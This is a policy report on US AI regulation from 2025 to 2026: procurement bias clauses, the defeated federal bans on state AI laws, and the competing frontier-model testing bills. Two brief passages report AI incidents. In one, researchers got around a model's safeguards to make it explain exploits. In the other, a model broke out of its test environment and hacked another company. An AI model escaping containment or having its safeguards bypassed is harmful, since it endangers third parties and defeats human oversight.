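The budget office's memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo's minimum requirement is a set of documents that vendors mostly have already: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its test results, user guidance, and a way to report bad outputs. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), dated 8 May, shows how far an agency can go beyond that minimum.

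The department wrote a contract clause requiring contractors to test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using prompt pairs where feasible, and to check every year that the system still complies. If the government finds a serious bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense or it can lose payment and eventually the contract. The clause also applies to subcontractors, but not yet to the contracts under which companies and universities run the department's laboratories, because officials found the policy hard to apply to research.

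Before buying AI, the department's own staff must also complete an impact assessment that considers civil rights, privacy and the need for bias testing. Colorado repealed its impact assessment requirement in the same month. So an order against "woke AI" has led a federal department to require some of the work that the Justice Department attacked when Colorado required it. The two requirements are not equivalent, since a buyer may set conditions that a state may not impose on everyone, and the department's letter does not make companies liable for disparate impact. But looking for demographic bias would turn up much of the same evidence.

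The clause forbids default answers that "promote or disadvantage" any party, ideology or viewpoint, and it also requires factual accuracy. Whoever runs the tests must decide whether an answer meets both requirements. The government approves the test questions, so a later administration could keep the clause unchanged and test for a different slant. The department's letter has no end date, so unless officials withdraw it, it will remain in force after the budget office's memo lapses on 11 December 2027.

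## The defeat of a federal ban on state AI laws, 2025

President Trump's order against state AI laws, which singled out Colorado's, came after Congress had twice refused to block such laws. Both attempts involved *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law. Adam Thierer of the right-leaning R Street Institute first proposed the idea in 2024. He drew on a 1998 act that barred state and local taxes on internet transactions, according to R Street's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

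In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", a 940-page budget bill that contained much of the president's agenda. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing existing AI laws as well as new ones. States had nearly 100 AI laws and were considering nearly 1,000 more, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for the bill and later admitted she hadn't known the ban was in it.

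### From the House to a 99–1 vote

The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions that are not mainly about the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore changed the ban so that states would have to pause their AI rules to receive additional federal broadband funds, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* explains. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* put the amount at stake at $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that later wording threatened the whole $42 billion broadband programme.

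Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) reports that the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it.

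Cruz nearly split these opponents. On Sunday 29 June he reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate. Under it, the ban would last five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of artists' likenesses. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis that night arguing that the text might not protect those laws, and advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders. One problem was a clause that let technology companies sue over obligations that "overly" burdened them.

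The next day Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, spent hours on Bannon's programme urging listeners to call their senators. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* reports Davis's claim that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening, though her office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. She and Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove the ban, and early on 1 July the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted for it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

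The margin makes the opposition look much larger than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so the 47 members of the Democratic caucus needed four Republican votes to remove the ban. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul were already opposed to it, and Susan Collins joined them late on Monday night. Neil Chilson, a technology-policy analyst quoted in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, said that Republican leaders then planned a unanimous vote to reunite the party before it passed the rest of the bill. He called the result a "really close win" for the ban's opponents.

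### What each group objected to

This table lists the objections and quotes Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Weigel's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025), the AI Now Institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing* and Nguyen's article. The attorneys general gave their reasons in a letter that November, which their national association summarised (NAAG, 2025). The last column applies the test for a shared criticism, which is whether the objection would be answered if outside experts could fully inspect AI systems and found them safe.

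| Group | Objection | Would a clean inspection answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety conservatives | "we don't beta-test on our kids" (Angela Paxton, Texas state senator) | Mostly |
| Populists | "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people" (Bannon) | No, the same people would be in charge |
| Defenders of states' rights | "a violation of state rights" (Greene) | No |
| Progressives | "the AI industry controls this White House" (Senator Chris Murphy) | No |
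| Advocates for workers | "harms faced by workers across industries" (Amba Kak, AI Now Institute) | Partly, but a tool that works well can still replace people |
| State attorneys general | Scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions with children and older people | Partly, but criminals can misuse a sound system |
| AI safety organisations | Immediate harms from chatbots, and long-term threats to humanity | Mostly, if inspectors could test for both |

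Only the child-safety conservatives and the AI safety organisations relied mainly on a shared technical criticism, that companies release systems nobody outside can properly check. The case of Matthew and Maria Raine, which became public after the vote, shows why this matters to parents. In September 2025 they testified to Congress about their 16-year-old son, who had taken his own life after a chatbot encouraged him. A family can read such a conversation afterwards but can't find out how often the model answers other teenagers the same way, or whether the company's own tests had revealed the problem.

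In the summer of 2025, even these groups campaigned to keep the states' power to act rather than for inspection, and few people mentioned catastrophic risk. Transformer guessed that a ban limited to state rules on extreme risks would have passed. Blackburn's conduct supports that guess, since she accepted the ban while she thought it spared the laws she cared about.

The other objections were mostly about power. Hawley wanted to defeat the proposal entirely, according to Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards. Davis accused "AI oligarchs" of wanting to steal copyrights, harm children for profit and "cancel conservatives". Among progressives, Ed Markey joined Cantwell in proposing an earlier amendment to remove the ban. Bernie Sanders also opposed it, and he has since called for a halt to new data centres and partial public ownership of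 AI companies, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All*. No safety test could resolve the objection of some religious conservatives, who oppose the attempt to build something greater than the human mind.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption worried first about the cost of complying with many different laws. Suppose 20 states each have their own rules, and each set costs a company $50,000 a year to follow. The total, $1 million, is half the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $2 million, but 0.001% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 billion. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* reports the argument that a patchwork of state laws therefore favours the same technology giants that the government is suing as monopolists. That cost is a good reason for start-ups to want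 one rule, but it does not explain why Microsoft and Meta lobbied for the ban.

State laws can also conflict. If one state makes companies keep children's chatbot conversations for a year as evidence, and another makes them delete the conversations after 30 days, no single product can comply with both. If one state requires a safety test every year and another every three months, the laws differ but don't conflict, because a company can satisfy both by testing every three months.

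Even when state laws don't directly conflict, a company may find it simplest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI* warned conservatives that a vote against the moratorium would empower California's legislature. That is a serious problem for Republicans who defended states' rights, because Texans cannot vote out California's legislators.

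The industry's allies argued that state rules would help China overtake the United States. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for an industry-funded political committee, asked whether people would rather have the United States or China control the technology. This argument depends on how much state laws slow American companies, and Vlasto gave no estimate. The argument also supports light regulation more than uniform regulation, since one strict federal law could slow companies more than several mild state laws. The Republican governors who opposed the ban also said they supported "American AI dominance."

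The Center for Data Innovation's *Critics Were Wrong About the AI Moratorium* (2025) calls the lack of a single digital market one of the European Union's biggest barriers to innovation. The German Marshall Fund agrees that a patchwork of rules hurts European start-ups but puts more weight on the shortage of investment capital.

The Center for Data Innovation also argues that states can fight many of AI's harms with laws that apply to any technology, such as existing bans on discrimination. Under a moratorium, people would keep their rights under those laws but might lack the evidence to use them. A rejected job applicant can sue under an existing discrimination law only after finding some sign that the hiring model discriminated, and many AI-specific laws require companies to look for such signs or disclose them.

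GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025) argues that a moratorium would give Congress time to write a national framework. Blackburn answered this in the Senate on 1 July: "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology." She listed privacy and AI bills that Congress had failed to pass, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Congress can also override state laws when it passes a national one, so it does not need to suspend them years earlier. Companies would bear the cost of differing state laws in the meantime, but the ban would have spared them that cost without giving the public any federal protection in return.

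### The second attempt, in the defence bill

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add preemption to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. This time the president openly supported the effort, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). In June he had reportedly approved of the compromise between Cruz and Blackburn, but he made no public statement before the vote.

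The coalition formed again to oppose the ban. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley, Paul and the governors of California, Florida and Arkansas among the opponents, and 36 attorneys general signed a letter against it. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the "best place" for the ban. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributed the defeat to the lack of a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws. Towards the end, the head of one industry-funded group endorsed a federal framework that the industry would have considered too broad six months earlier.

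### The executive order of 11 December 2025

The president then tried to get part of the same result without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and told the department to deny some broadband money to states that had them, reviving Cruz's method. It also told the president's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

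That draft could not propose to override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data-centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on states' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions addressed some of the objections from July, but they limit only the proposal to Congress, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) pointed out. The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026. By late April, however, the Commerce Department had published neither its list nor the broadband rules, both due on 11 March, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

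The Federal Trade Commission also missed that deadline for its statement on when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws. It later proposed a statement and took public comments until 31 July. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the commission would consider it deceptive for a company to distort a model's answers towards an undisclosed goal, including an ideological one. Civil-rights groups and conservatives could share this complaint about hidden choices, but here the administration uses it against state laws.

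The order had suggested arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Justice Department did not make that argument in its complaint when it joined xAI's case against Colorado in April (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026), so the case would not have tested it.

In August the department supported another xAI lawsuit, against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Both legislative chambers had passed the ban almost unanimously, and it took effect on 1 August. The department objected that it was broader than federal law and could cover an artificial image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) cites an estimate that xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including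 about 23,000 of children. The department's objection may be sound, but it would probably not have reassured parents who had trusted the order's child-safety exemption.

The order has not stopped states from legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. It may still have discouraged some laws, because White House officials have called legislators in Republican states to seek changes to bills they disliked. If a sponsor quietly weakens or drops a bill after such a call, there is no court record, so the number of lawsuits understates the order's influence.

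### Whether agreeing on a veto was the easy part

Kak, who opposed the ban, said on the AI Now Institute's website, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," but she thought it was harder to say what they did want. The events of 2025 support her view, except that blocking the ban was not easy either. Cruz almost secured it by offering one group an exemption. The coalition survived partly because lawyers found faults in the exemption's wording within hours, and a better-drafted one might have worked.

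The coalition also had the unusual advantage of not having to agree on a common rule, because its members were defending the states' power to regulate. Texas could protect children, and California could regulate AI developers. Unions and conservatives had made a similar choice in 2015, when they supported an education law that let each state decide how to evaluate teachers.

Some members have since called for federal oversight of AI. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, urged the president to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). These populists had objected about power, but their new demand depends on inspecting the models and resembles what AI safety organisations have long wanted. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive law that makes safety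 and transparency part of AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

That is fewer than the 40 who opposed the first ban or the 36 who opposed the second. The drop is consistent with Kak's remark, but it is weak evidence because different people organised the letters and an attorney general may decline to sign for many reasons.

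Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, also insisted that a federal law must leave state AI laws in place and let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. Congressional supporters of preemption want the opposite, so a bargain would probably have to offer strong federal rules in exchange for weaker state powers. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) had already ruled out a bargain with weak federal rules, arguing in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that weak regulation is as bad as none. A strong federal law might win them over, but Greene's objection to losing state power would still apply.

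## Attempts to write a federal testing requirement, 2025 to 2026

Members of Congress who wanted a federal testing rule had to agree on its text, unlike the groups that twice defeated a federal ban on state AI laws. From 2025 they proposed bills with various ways for outsiders to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) or to check developers' own tests. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, but the proposed terms had changed, most of all on state law.

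### Developers as their own examiners

An AI company usually decides how to test its own model, runs the tests and judges whether the results are good enough for release. Suppose a company gives a new model 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon, and the model refuses them all. A model that complies with 0.3% of such requests would still refuse all 1,000 about one time in 20, and it would help with about 3,000 requests if people later made a million of them.

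A longer test would reduce this uncertainty, but only for requests like those in the test. The refusal rate is a proxy for safe behaviour, and people who want to misuse a model will try things the testers did not think of. For example, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so that it would identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them.

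Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills and had prompted them to attempt complex attacks. It had not yet released one of the models involved, so a rule that applied only at release might have come too late.

In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." They were asking for a vote on their own testing bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

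The two senators' criticism passes the identity test. Both would have to withdraw it if independent experts with full access repeated the companies' tests, got the same results and found that those results predicted how models behaved in use.

### What three states already require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 had all become law by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three concern models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains what they have in common.

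Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce *catastrophic risk*, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report on each new model that includes their risk assessments. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days in California, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

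SB 53 and the RAISE Act let people read what a company tested and what it concluded, but they don't require anyone else to repeat the tests. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire outside auditors. A federal law that displaced these three statutes would leave the public with less protection unless it matched them.

### Who would test a model, and who could stop it

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally, but he wanted a firmer process "so we know that it's going to be done going forward". A later administration can end an informal practice without telling anyone.

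Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. In July they turned its rules on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. A group of senators negotiated another draft that summer, and in November three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act.

The table draws on FPF's analysis for the June draft and on the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the July bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the Senate draft. The last row comes from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

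| Proposal | Who checks | What they check | Who could stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Licensed outside firms, every six months | Compliance, and whether the developer handles catastrophic risk adequately | A court, if an attorney general asks for an injunction | No state laws on developing AI models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Outside auditors every year, plus a licensed firm at all times for the biggest developers | Compliance, and for the biggest developers whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The Commerce Secretary, for up to 45 or 90 days at a time | No state rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits or incident reports |
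| Senate draft, September | In dispute | The most advanced models | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Federal law overrides state AI laws |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | An outside reviewer | Developers' safety work | The government, in an emergency | States can adopt stronger rules |

The choice of agency may affect how much the public learns about AI safety tests. Trahan said that putting AI safety in the Commerce Department would keep it "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than buried in the national security agencies. The Energy Department, which Hawley and Blumenthal chose, runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Its staff are used to handling dangerous secrets, but outsiders might learn less from tests there.

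A bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let a third agency, the Department of Homeland Security, order a shutdown in some emergencies. Companies that disobeyed an order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. The Republican senator John Kennedy also proposed a kill switch, but one that companies would control.

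### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Under the July bill, anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly outside audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would have to retain an *independent verification organisation*, a firm licensed by the Commerce Department with access to unredacted records at any time.

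A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

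This procedure would give the government a new power but also limit it. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June, the Commerce Department had used a different power, export controls, to restrict Fable 5 and another Anthropic model. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. A company might welcome the FRONTIER Act for its hearings and deadlines, and a safety advocate might welcome it because it would let the government stop a model.

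The test for "acceptable" risk is much vaguer than the procedure. Verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $20 billion. A verifier who sees a 10% chance of that disaster expects $2 billion in damage and passes the model. Another who sees a 60% chance expects $12 billion in damage and fails it. Too few such disasters have happened for anyone to know which estimate is better. The wording could help opponents agree on a bill, but they would then disagree about almost every model that a verifier failed.

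Stopping a model also means nobody learns what it would have done on the market. The company can therefore call the order an expensive mistake while the regulator says it prevented a disaster.

Developers would choose and presumably pay their verifiers, which would give verifiers a reason to keep their clients happy. The bill's safeguards against this are federal licences, a ban on material misrepresentations and a yearly report by Congress's auditors on whether the verifiers are independent. Direct government testing would avoid this conflict of interest, but the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff. FPF describes independent verification as a middle ground between company self-assessment and government review.

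The size limits might also fail to cover some dangerous models. The amount of computing used in training is a proxy for what a model can do, and the bill would let officials raise the limit but does not mention a power to lower it. Suppose a dangerous model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods halve that figure every year. After two years, a company could train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the legal threshold. The June draft at least required yearly advice on updating its definitions, starting in 2028.

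Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day, rising to $10 million a day for defying a stop order. A company with annual revenue of $5 billion, the minimum for the top tier, takes in about $13.7 million a day, so the maximum fines would be about 7% and 73% of its revenue. For a company ten times as big, they would be about 0.7% and 7%, so the threat of criminal charges for wilfully defying an order might matter more than the fine.

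### State law as the price of a federal rule

Industry, civil-society groups and labour opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Safety groups objected mainly to the draft's three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulated AI development. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought it gave the public too little in exchange.

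Trahan's office replied that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, because it would make much of their content national and state attorneys general could still enforce it. That fairly describes many of the duties, but a state that later found a gap in them could not have closed it until the ban expired.

The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the ban, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. The July bill listed the subjects states could not regulate and left states free to protect children, regulate companies that use AI and set rules for their own agencies. It was still meant to displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The three-year limit does not appear in Trahan's summary of the July bill, although Roll Call still mentioned one in September. If the limit was gone, states would have permanently lost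 a smaller set of powers.

The title of ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) summarizes the group's position. Another commentator, quoted on Capitol Releases, welcomed the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gave officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so if it displaced state laws immediately, companies could spend half a year with no detailed requirements from either level of government.

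*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, identified a more lasting danger. Technology companies might persuade a court to strike down the federal reporting duties as a violation of the First Amendment, as xAI argued about Colorado's law. The ban on state rules could survive that ruling because nothing in the bill tied it to those duties. The commentary suggested adding a sentence to link them, which seems easy and would not require either party to give up anything it had openly asked for.

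Republican sponsors had reasons to keep some preemption. Obernolte wanted to give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and the lawmakers promised in their summary to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. A uniform national rule helped make outside audits acceptable to the Republicans.

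### Why the Senate talks stalled

The Senate negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They published no text. According to the Reuters report that Stan summarised, their draft would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block the release of some unsafe models, though the senators were still discussing how much power to give the government.

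Lawmakers had not settled who would run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Republicans generally stressed the role of industry. Thom Tillis, who cast the only vote for a ban on state AI laws in 2025, wanted companies to work out how to regulate themselves first, after which Congress could "codify some of" the results. Officials would see only the results companies shared if companies ran the tests, but government testing would require companies to hand over models worth billions of dollars.

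Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the talks and wanted a stronger bill. In September she called for strong federal standards with independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that disputes over how far to go would make progress difficult.

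Most Senate bills need 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so they would have needed at least seven Democrats even if every Republican voted yes, and Hawley and Rand Paul had already opposed one ban on state laws. For each Republican who voted no over preemption, supporters would have needed another Democrat, probably one who shared Cantwell's doubts.

The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said he was frustrated and that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Cruz did not name the clause that divided the negotiators, but the one on testing is a likely candidate, since Stan had described testing as the main fight two weeks earlier.

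Cruz also blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to new models before release. That access would have given outsiders time to look for faults the developer had missed, but it would have done less about incidents like the one in July, which happened inside a company during a test.

Lack of time and President Trump's views on AI made agreement harder. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess, until after the election. Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Republican leaders had little reason to use scarce time on a bill he might veto. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and was unlikely in the weeks after them.

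The public case for a bill had just become stronger, because several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned in early September that their companies' products could threaten human survival. Solender noted that Congress most often cooperates across party lines during crises. This crisis led to letters, a new caucus and renewed interest in old bills, but no vote on a testing law.

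### The case for voluntary commitments

Companies and the government already had voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that created a process for some developers to share models with the government before release, so that officials could look for security risks. By mid-September, leading AI companies had also signed voluntary agreements to let outsiders see more of how they develop frontier models.

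House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that AI companies "can self-police" and could slow down on their own if they thought it necessary. He feared that the United States would lose its lead over China if development halted. The concern about China is a better argument against a moratorium than against testing, because a company can keep developing a model while outsiders examine it.

Voluntary agreements can also start in weeks, without 60 votes in the Senate, and companies and officials can change the tests as soon as models improve. A statute written around today's models may require the wrong tests within a year. Companies may share more about a failed test with officials who cannot fine them for it. Tillis's plan is meant to keep these advantages by letting industry experiment before Congress makes anything compulsory.

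Voluntary agreements are weak because a company can leave when complying hurts its business. Suppose three companies promise to give outside testers six weeks with every new model. If one skips this step, it reaches customers six weeks before an equally fast rival, and the other two have a reason to skip it next time. A law removes much of that temptation because it binds all three, but it works only if the fine or the threat of a stop order outweighs the value of a six-week lead.

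Some companies also wanted a law, but they wanted to set its terms. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. A company that expects regulation may sincerely support testing and still prefer a version that costs it less.

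### The coalition letter of 16 September

As the Senate talks faltered, 20 organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter, which ARI (2026) published. The signatories included Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group that promotes marriage and family life. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and several AI safety organisations also signed, as did Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had criticised insurers' unexplainable software.

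They wrote that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do" or whether companies kept their own safety commitments. This extends the shared criticism about opacity and self-testing to a whole industry. They asked the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and minimum federal requirements that states could add to.

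The letter left open most of what a testing law has to settle. It did not name an agency, specify how safe a model must be, or include a power to block releases. It listed child safety and whistleblower protection as worthy subjects but left them out of its minimum demands. This kept the text short enough for a family-policy group and a consumer group to sign. Senators who wanted to satisfy both groups would still have had to write the difficult clauses themselves.

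The demand about states is the most specific, because senators can check any bill against it. Neither the Senate draft nor the July version of the FRONTIER Act met it. Public Knowledge, a technology-policy group, signed the letter but also supported the FRONTIER Act, so at least one signatory was willing to accept less than the letter's stated minimum.

The coalition behind the September letter was also narrower than the one that had defeated the ban on state laws. The earlier coalition included Republican governors, the Teamsters and the National Association of Evangelicals. Most of the letter's signatories were consumer, good-government or AI safety groups, and few were conservative. The more specific demands may have deterred some allies, or the organisers may have asked fewer people.

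A broader group, including Bannon, Bernie Sanders and Trahan, had met the day before at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. The Pro-Human AI Declaration had also used the label "pro-human" in March 2026. The label resembles the abstract formulas that Sunstein described, because Bannon and Sanders can both endorse it without agreeing on who should test a model. The letter attracted fewer prominent names from the right, but it gave legislators something they could turn into law.

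### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026 and will take control on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If Democrats follow seniority, Cantwell, a critic of weak preemption deals, would lead the Commerce Committee and take charge of the Senate's main AI bill. Before the elections, Lieu had suggested to his party's leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House.

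The SAFE AI Act outline appeared 16 days after the election. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, gave different reasons for supporting it. Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself," and wanted fines and emergency powers to protect the public. Maloy said companies should show "they've done their homework" and stressed that her state, Utah, could set its own safeguards. Jacobs wanted a federal floor so that states could offer more protection. Maloy's wording suits conservatives who want Washington to leave states alone, and the same clause satisfies both positions.

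The three published a full discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. At about the same time, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds the same basic structure in all three proposals, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models.

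None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The election probably contributed, because Democrats no longer had to offer Republican committee chairs preemption in return for a vote. But the sponsors had already narrowed the preemption in July under pressure from safety groups, so the election may have sped up a change that was under way.

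Trump can still veto any of these bills, but his administration's practice has moved closer to them. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of how the administration already handles releases. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The president could sign a testing law without changing his administration's current practice much, or decide he does not need one. Without a statute, a later president could drop the audits, which was Hawley's worry about informal testing.

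Trahan published a summary of her revised bill on 19 November, the same day as the SAFE AI outline, and promised the full text later. The revised bill drops the ban on stronger state laws, meeting a central demand of the September letter. This change also removes the uniform national rule that Obernolte and his Republican colleagues had presented as a benefit of the July bill. It is unclear how many of them will support the new version. If the president vetoes it, an override would take 290 votes in the House with every member voting, so Trahan would need dozens of Republicans.

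## What studies of legislators, voters and past laws show

State legislators have already faced a problem similar to Trahan's search for Republican votes. Between 2019 and 2022, a few states passed the first American laws regulating AI, some with almost no opposition and one on a party-line vote. To learn why the votes differed, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed legislators and then traced laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado through their hearings, amendments and votes.

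### What divided state legislators

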